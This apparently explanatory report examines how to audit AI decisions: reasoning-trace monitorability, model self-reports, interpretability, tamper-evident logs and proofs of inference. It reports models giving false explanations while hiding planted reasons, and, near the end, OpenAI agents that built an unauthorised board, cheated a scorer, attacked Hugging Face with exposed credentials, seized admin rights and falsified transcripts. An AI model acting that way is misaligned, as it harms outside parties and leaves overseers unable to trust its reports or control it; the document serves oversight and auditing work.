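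Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" and noted that reading traces had been one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

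The precedent is worth taking seriously because a looped model can be made deeper after training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts that a looped model is no more opaque than an ordinary one of equal depth. But a developer could train a looped model with a few loops, using little compute, and increase the number later, whereas nobody can add layers to an ordinary model once it is in use. The deepest looped model in the academic literature was trained with up to 32 loops and then run with 64.

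In response to OpenAI's defence, *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that it would be "extremely bad news" if rising capability alone caused the decline, and that giving up looped transformers would then not reverse it. Pachocki has also said that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

The two sides had recently agreed on what developers should do. Pachocki and one of the critics, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, were both among the roughly forty signatories of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues (TNW, 2026). The paper asked developers to publish monitorability results, with their methods and limitations, and to consider both those results and the model's capabilities before training or releasing a model.

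### Five disclosures and an audit

Davies and Bearman turn that request into a list of disclosures. They reason that monitoring a trace works only if the trace exists and is needed, people can read it, it is faithful, a monitor can use it to catch harm, and it adds something to watching the model's actions. They chose one disclosure for each condition from 21 candidates, then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and gave all three identical marks.

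| Disclosure | What the developer would provide | Mark for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the trace | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, each aimed at a different kind of failure | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
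| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone | Full |

A partial mark usually means a company tested only one area, published the result outside its system cards, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Even for uplift, the companies used such different tasks and metrics that readers cannot directly compare their figures. The audit relied on what the companies chose to publish, so Davies and Bearman want someone to repeat it with access to the models' raw traces.

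Access to the traces matters most, because outsiders cannot reproduce the other scores without them. Developers may refuse access because competitors could train their own models on raw traces, and because a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to governments, accredited researchers and similar bodies. Several developers have already shared raw traces under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt and colleagues have proposed that developers report, with outside verification, the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. For the toy network, that length is 4 without the loop and 8 with it.

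OpenAI published its findings about Astra's reduced monitorability on the day it released the model. The disclosure drew heavy scrutiny, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released the model knowing the results. They suggest that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

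## Can asking the model afterwards, or looking inside it, reveal the real reasons?

When a reasoning trace is missing or unreliable, an investigator can still ask the model for its reasons afterwards, as Crane did with the PocketOS agent. Someone with internal access can also examine the computation that produced the decision. Asking is much easier, but researchers can check whether the answer is true only when they already know the real reason, so they usually plant one.

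### Asking a model why

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted reasons in the reasoning traces of three open-weight models. When given requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then added a first-person reason for excluding him to the trace and let the model continue from there. Some reasons were plausible, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme and expressed hatred of humans. Across 50 such requests, the share of lists that included the expected item fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

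The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Disclosed an extreme reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Many of the other replies gave a respectable reason unrelated to the planted one, such as wanting to cover several fields of science. Before one of these replies, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that it had excluded Einstein out of resentment towards humanity, and added, "I can't reveal that irrational bias." In that case, at least, the model had the planted reason available and still gave a false explanation.

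The set-up probably made disclosure less likely. In the sample conversations that Hao and colleagues print, the system prompt tells the model that its reasoning is private and that the user can't see it without permission. The paper also states in one passage that only the answers that had changed got the follow-up question, but in another that all 30,000 did. If all 30,000 did, some of DeepSeek-R1's replies were about lists that still included the item, so the model had nothing to disclose in them.

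### Asking about a particular hint

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations*, got an apparently opposite result. In December 2025, Mehta tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions with a hint that always pointed to a wrong answer, such as a tag marking option B as verified. Under ordinary instructions, only 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, suggested answers or metadata, and whether these had influenced their reasoning. In 99.4% of cases, they said they had noticed the hint.

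Both results can be true because the questions were different. Mehta's follow-up described what to look for, and the hint was in the user's message, so a model could answer correctly by rereading the conversation. Hao and colleagues asked an open question, and the answer was in text that the model had been told was private. When they put an extreme reason in the user's message instead, DeepSeek-R1 readily explained that the user had told it to leave the item out.

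Noticing a hint is also different from being influenced by it. In 382 of Mehta's trials, a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Mehta classes the follow-up answers as 65 admissions and 317 denials. Since nearly every model said it had noticed the hint, most of the 317 denials must have been about its influence, although Mehta doesn't explain this. On that reading, models that had followed a hint without mentioning it denied its influence 83% of the time.

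Mehta warns that asking about hints invites the answer yes, so even the 99.4% may be too high. In a separate test, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported hints in 68.2% of trials. A leading question can still give an investigator an idea to test, but the investigator has to suspect the right cause first, and Crane, who didn't, could only ask why.

### Can models introspect at all?

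These experiments leave open whether a model can report on its internal state at all, or only guess from the text of the conversation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's activations while leaving its text alone. The first step was to find a pattern of activations for a concept, such as bread:

concept vector = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for the same request with other words

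Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say yes and then name the concept. If it wrote the concept's name first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

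Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The injected vectors did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the results. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming detections only as a way to mention the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey let it name any concept if it had detected nothing, and it still detected and named the injected one in 18% of 50 trials. These tests cover only the detection and the name. Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt intense or unnatural, and Lindsey found no way to verify such details.

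Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it did something. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The claim of intent was false, since the model had not chosen the word in either case.

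*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter test. It injects a concept into the model during the first part of a conversation and stops before asking about it, so the transcript is the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's replies still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided free-form answers, which need a judge. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and scored only the first token of the reply. Three small models found the right position 44%, 54% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance.

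These rates cannot be compared directly with Lindsey's 20%, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. One of the models also reported a position in more than a third of the trials without an injection.

Models can sometimes detect a strong, artificial signal in their own activations, but Lindsey calls this ability "highly unreliable". Nobody has shown that models can reliably report the many weaker influences behind an ordinary decision.

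### Activation patching

Zou and colleagues also wanted to know which parts of the network produced the reports. They used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on one input and save its activations.
2. Run it under a different condition that leads to a different output.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations of one part of the network with the saved ones.
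4. See whether the output moves towards that of the first run. If it does, this part carries some of the difference between the two.

In symbols, for each part of the network,

patched value = second run's value + m × (first run's value − second run's value)

where m is 1 for the parts to be replaced and 0 for the rest.

The small loan network from earlier shows how this works. With the applicant's real debt, its two middle units output 0.1 and 0.4, and the score is −0.35, a refusal. With no debt, they output 0.82 and 0, and the score is 1.53. Copying only the first unit's value from the debt-free run into the original run gives

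1.5 × 0.82 − 2.0 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.73

Copying only the second unit's value gives

1.5 × 0.1 − 2.0 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.45

Either replacement turns the refusal into an approval. The refusal needed both units, so it would be misleading to say that one unit caused it.

Zou and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Replacing most heads' outputs made almost no difference, but in each model, one or two heads in a later layer had a large effect on which position the model reported. A separate group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether it reported any position. When the researchers combined later-layer outputs from an injection at one word with middle-layer outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position of the word used for the later-layer outputs.

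Patching gives better evidence of causes than asking the model, because it intervenes in the computation. However, the result depends on which two runs the researcher compares, much as a Shapley value depends on its baseline. Patching shows which parts of the model matter, but not what their numbers mean.

### Attribution graphs and the sum 36 + 59

An *attribution graph* is an attempt to show both. It is a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next token, with labels that people can read. To make one, researchers first train a second set of components, called transcoders, to imitate parts of the network. Transcoders break the activations down into a very large number of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one might be labelled "a number ending in 6".

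They then run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

strength of the link from s to t = activation of s × effect on t of one unit of s

Researchers remove the weak links and group similar features to get a graph small enough to read. The graph describes an imitation of the original network, so they should also test it on the original, for example by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

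The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

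When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but it isn't the one in the graph. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while it had to find its own way of adding in order to predict text.

Barez and colleagues describe another case from the same research, in which the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would produce that answer. Someone reading only the written steps would have thought the model had calculated the cosine.

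These are successes, and the researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good graph leaves things out:

- It covers a single prompt, so the method it shows for 36 + 59 may not be the one the model uses for other sums.
- It doesn't fully explain attention, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The graph can show that information moved from one token to another without showing why the model looked there.
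- The transcoders are only approximations. Zou and colleagues avoided them for this reason, since their features may not match what the network itself computes.

### Could another explanation fit just as well?

Even if a graph or a patching result passes every test, other explanations might pass too. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first". Both algorithms always give the same output, so testing the network from outside can't show which one it uses, though one would hope that looking inside could.

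Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on simple logical functions of that kind, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They judged the candidates by the field's usual standards. More than one *circuit* (a subset of the network's parts) could reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal causes and effects, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

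The usual standard for matching an algorithm to a network is called *causal abstraction*. Researchers propose a map that links each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. Then they take two inputs, copy the chosen activations from the second run into the first, and make the same swap in the algorithm. The algorithm passes if this always holds:

network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap

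Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it gives a correct causal abstraction of the model, so a weakness in this test is also a problem for their definition.

Sutter and colleagues found a serious problem in 2025. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the map between them can be as complicated as one likes. The map can then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. In one experiment, they found maps that gave a perfect score on a task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence, even though the language models had random weights and could not do the task.

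The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, which can't do much computing themselves. This blocks the trivial result, but only by assuming that networks store information in a simple form. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction means little without some such assumption. Méloux and colleagues discuss another reply, which is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. That should rule out more explanations, but it may still leave more than one.

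Even so, tests can rule out some internal explanations. If an explanation implies that suppressing a feature will change the model's answer, and the answer stays the same, the explanation is wrong. Passing the test does not prove that an explanation is the only right one, so if a vendor claims to have found "the circuit" for a decision, an auditor should ask which alternatives the vendor ruled out.

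### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the problem easier by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a researcher to follow.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find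 the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by holding every part of the network outside them at its average value, and the models could still do the tasks. When they removed only the circuits, performance collapsed. They accept that this isn't a perfect test of faithfulness, because holding parts at their averages also disturbs the network.

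More convincing evidence came from a circuit that determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. If the model counts this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The researchers tested the full model on such lists, and it made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation deserves more confidence when it predicts a failure nobody has yet seen than when it only fits known cases.

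A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

Sparse models may still help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. They call these results preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of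 the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Putting activations into words

The newest methods work on large models and produce plain English. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text z, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error:

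error = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

A text that captures more of the information in the activation should allow a better reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations with it.

They give two reasons to prefer using an NLA to asking the model. A model questioned afterwards can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn when it acted, whereas an NLA works from a single activation recorded at the time. The model may also answer dishonestly.

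One of their cases shows how investigators can combine the tools. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result when it wrote its answer.

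In another case, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA texts did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is good evidence that the reward influenced the answer.

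However, NLA texts often include false statements about the model's input, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several tokens. They recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard NLA training makes the texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. It proposes a training method that keeps this usefulness while adding fewer of those details.

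*Activation oracles*, a related tool, answer specific questions about activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends them for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed course during its reasoning, but reports that they still hallucinate frequently. As with Mehta's follow-up question, the wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rephrased questions to their own oracles, scores moved by up to 10%.

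For someone who wants the reason for a decision, the most relevant test is whether these tools can identify its cause. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, showed a model 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. A second language model then tried to determine from the NLA text alone whether the square was the cause. Its score rose early in the NLA's training and then levelled off. Changes to the method that helped on most of their other tests did not help on this one.

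*Would this change your answer* (2026) tested a similar problem. A language model read a transcript and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour of the model under study. In some trials, it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a tool that lists active features. Bazzani and Mossing report that such tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. The direct way to find out is to change the input and run the model again, as with the debt in the toy loan network. The paper points out that anyone with access to the model can do this.

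## What makes a decision log auditable, and what can it prove?

Rerunning the model on a changed input helps only if someone kept an exact record of the original run. A decision log is meant to provide that record, but readers have to trust whoever kept the log unless they can check it.

### What one entry has to hold

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs everything that could have affected the output and everything that people and software then did with it. Take a bank that gives loan applications to a language model, which looks up the bank's lending policy and can query a credit agency. A full entry for one refusal might look like this:

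| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | Application 4471: income £31,000, existing debt £14,200, loan requested £8,000 |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, version 12, in full; loan officer's note: "I'd turn this one down" |
| Prompt | The complete text sent to the model, including the bank's standing instructions |
| Versions | Exact release of the model, serving software, type and number of chips |
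| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, meaning that the software always picks the highest-scoring token |
| Tool calls | Query to the credit agency; reply: one missed payment, March 2025 |
| Output | The reasoning trace in full; "Refuse"; stated reason: debt above 40% of income |
| Human approval | Officer 118 confirmed the refusal |
| Times | 14 May 2026: request 10:02:11, query 10:02:13, output 10:02:19, approval 10:02:31 |

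The bank has to keep the documents themselves, because a link to "the current lending policy" will lead to a different text next year. Recording only the model's brand name is not enough either, since a vendor can change the model without changing the name.

With this entry, an auditor can confirm that the bank used version 12 of its policy, that the recorded debt was 46% of the recorded income, and that the model's input included the loan officer's note. If the applicant's payslips show a higher income, the auditor also knows that the model used the wrong income figure.

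But the auditor can't tell whether the note caused the refusal. The note, the debt and the missed payment were all in the model's input, and nothing in the entry shows how much each one mattered. The log is good evidence that the model gave the 40% limit as its reason, but not that this was the real reason. The auditor also can't tell whether the credit agency's reply was true. For the human review, the log contains only Officer 118's click confirming the refusal 12 seconds after the model produced it, which suggests a quick look at best.

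### Hash chains

A log is weak evidence if the bank can rewrite it after a complaint. The usual protection is a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

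hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. A toy version shows how this works. Let the entries be the numbers 20, 35 and 50, and start from 1. To get each new hash, multiply the last one by 7, add the entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101:

h₁ = 7 × 1 + 20 = 27

h₂ = 7 × 27 + 35 = 224, remainder 22

h₃ = 7 × 22 + 50 = 204, remainder 2

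If someone later changes the 35 to 36, h₂ becomes 23 and h₃ becomes 9, so anyone who remembers that the last hash was 2 will notice. With this toy function, a forger could hide the change by also changing the 50 to 43, which brings the last hash back to 2. Real hash functions are designed to make finding such a second change infeasible.

If the bank holds the only copy of the chain, it can still alter the log undetected. It could edit the officer's note out of entry 4471, recompute every later hash in moments, and present a chain with no visible flaw. So the latest hash also has to be held by someone else, such as a regulator, an auditor or a newspaper that prints it. If the bank sends out its latest hash every night, it can no longer change yesterday's entries without detection, although it can still change today's. The hash is only a short string, so it reveals almost nothing about customers.

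Such a log is *tamper-evident*. The bank can still delete or alter entries, but comparing the log with the deposited hash will reveal the change.

### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward for an applicant who wants to check a single entry, because recomputing the latest hash takes all the later entries as well. A *Merkle tree* solves this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash is left, called the root. For four entries:

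root = H( H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), H(H(e₃), H(e₄)) )

To check that e₃ is in the log, the applicant needs only H(e₄) and the combined hash of the first two entries, so the other customers' entries stay private. The applicant hashes e₃, combines it with those two values in order, and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the check, so a log with a million entries needs about 20.

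### False and missing entries

Both structures protect entries only from the moment they enter the log. If the bank's software records an income of £13,000 instead of £31,000, or never records the officer's note, every hash will still be correct.

Outside records are the best defence against both problems. The bank could give every applicant the hash of their entry on the day of the decision. If that hash is not under the published root, the applicant would have proof that the bank left the entry out or changed it. To detect false entries, someone has to compare the log with a source the bank doesn't control, such as the applicant's payslips or the credit agency's own log.

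### Replay, and why identical prompts give different answers

Investigators can also check a log by *replay*, which means running the recorded model on the recorded input to see whether it produces the recorded output. When they replay an agent, they give the model the recorded replies from its tools instead of running the tools again, so that they don't send a command like volumeDelete a second time.

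Random sampling makes an output harder to reproduce, but a log can record the seed from which the software generated its random numbers. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. At zero, the software picks that token without a random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

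In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports an experiment with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The lab sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model generates the rest of each from different text.

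The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small relative to 10²⁰ that the computer loses it. Thinking Machines Lab attributes a model's different answers to the same prompt to *batching*. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the software picks the fastest order of addition for the size of the batch. The size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The lab rejects a common theory that the order of addition varies because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating a single matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time.

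These differences are usually tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In a borderline loan application, for example, "Refuse" and "Approve" might be almost tied, and the number of other requests on the server could then determine which one the applicant gets.

Like batch size, hardware can affect a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences when researchers changed the number of chips or the chip version, especially in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. The bank's entry should therefore include the hardware.

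Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by fixing the order of addition. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, another widely used serving program, compared with 61.5% for the improved version from Thinking Machines. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so they can replay answers sampled at temperatures above zero.

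A successful replay proves more when the output is long. If 1,000 tokens of reasoning come out exactly as recorded, the bank very probably used the recorded model and prompt. If the whole output is the word "Refuse", many other models and prompts would have produced it too. On ordinary servers, a replay could fail because the log is false or because the batch was a different size. On deterministic servers with the same hardware and software, a failed replay means that the record is wrong or incomplete.

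An auditor who can reproduce the refusal can also replay the entry without the officer's note, a hint test that reading the log cannot replace.

### Proving which rule a decision-maker used

Replay requires the model's weights, which most vendors keep secret. *Accountable algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017), a law review article, addresses this kind of conflict between secrecy and oversight by applying tools from cryptography to automated decisions. One aim of the work, which Balkinization's *accountable algorithms* (2016) summarises, is *procedural regularity*, meaning that decisions are made "under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases".

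For a bank with a secret lending rule, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a *commitment* c = H(rule, r), where r is a long random number that it keeps secret. The bank can't change the rule later without breaking the match with c. Without r, an outsider could guess likely rules and check each guess against the published hash.
2. For each application, the bank also commits to the applicant's data.
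3. Along with the decision, the bank supplies a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed rule gives this decision for the committed data. Such a proof convinces the reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The abstract of a related talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, describes how to build audit logs from these two tools so that the public can verify the logs' integrity. An applicant could then confirm that the bank used the same rule for everyone, even if the rule stays secret.

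A bank can prove procedural regularity, meaning that it applied the same rule to everyone, even if the rule is a bad one, such as refusing all applicants from one postcode. But its prior commitment to the rule prevents it from substituting a more respectable one once a case begins, so a court has a definite rule to examine.

### What proofs cost for language models

Such a proof takes little computation for a rule with a few conditions, but for a language model it has to cover billions of multiplications per token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving one run took 388.3 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds.

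Costs have fallen a great deal since then. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a program that proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving the tokens still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, but at public prices it costs only 6.4 cents, which a bank could easily pay for each disputed refusal.

The proof is large, at 134.8 MiB, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. It also covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable to prove exactly. On a standard text, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The bank would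 have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions, because the proof doesn't cover the original model.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. By default, each proof checks a single token, and the system doesn't check random sampling.

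Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, an independent proposal despite its name, objects that a whole-number model is not the one customers use. Song would leave the vendor's ordinary software unchanged, have it commit to a record of the computation, and prove only randomly chosen pieces. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks will find a fault with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

A vendor that gets half the computation wrong will pass ten checks about once in 1,000 attempts. A dishonest vendor might retry until it passes, so Song's default is 105 checks of each of three kinds. With half the work wrong, the chance of passing 105 checks is 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, and the chance of passing at least once in 2⁶⁴ attempts is still below one in a trillion.

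This method is good at catching a vendor that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it is poorly suited to a loan decision. A refusal may depend on one token, and at the default settings a vendor could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer with no guarantee of detection. Song acknowledges that the system does not protect against small changes to the output. It is also slow so far. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450.2 seconds.

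Other researchers accept weaker checks in return for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the vendor puts the network's activations into a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network for the client to check. This is a weaker check than zkLLM's, so the 5.8 milliseconds can't be compared directly with zkLLM's 388.3 seconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its commitments and proofs add 0.97% to the running time of a model with 13 billion parameters.

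A vendor could also sign a receipt naming the model it used, but Song objects that this is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". The signature stops the vendor from later denying that it made the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

Even a perfect proof of inference shows only that a particular model gives a particular output for a particular input. If the credit agency invented the missed payment, the proof is still valid. Song lists the truth of tool outputs among the things the system does not cover. The proof also does not show which part of the input mattered. That would need a separate proof about the explanation itself.

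### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to work from a very large volume of logs. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove non-public information from the published text.

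The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, each with an agent's actions and its raw reasoning trace. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board the agents had set up.

The investigators used these to reconstruct much of what happened. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were impossible, and they were supposed to work in isolation. On 8 July one of them started the board, and about 1,200 eventually used it, mostly to look for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators also matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which showed who had assigned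 work to whom.

The agents' reasoning traces also gave evidence of motive, which a log of commands alone would not have shown. The traces suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. This evidence has the weaknesses of all reasoning traces, but it came from many agents and was consistent with what they did and what they wrote to one another.

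### Falsified transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some found ways to make the transcripts record actions different from the ones they took. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about.

All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out, since a better falsification would be harder to spot. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators.

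A hash chain would not have helped with these entries, because they were false when the system wrote them, but it could have helped with the message board. By the time OpenAI copied the board's messages on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the board somewhere else each day, anyone could have checked for later changes.

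### What else was missing

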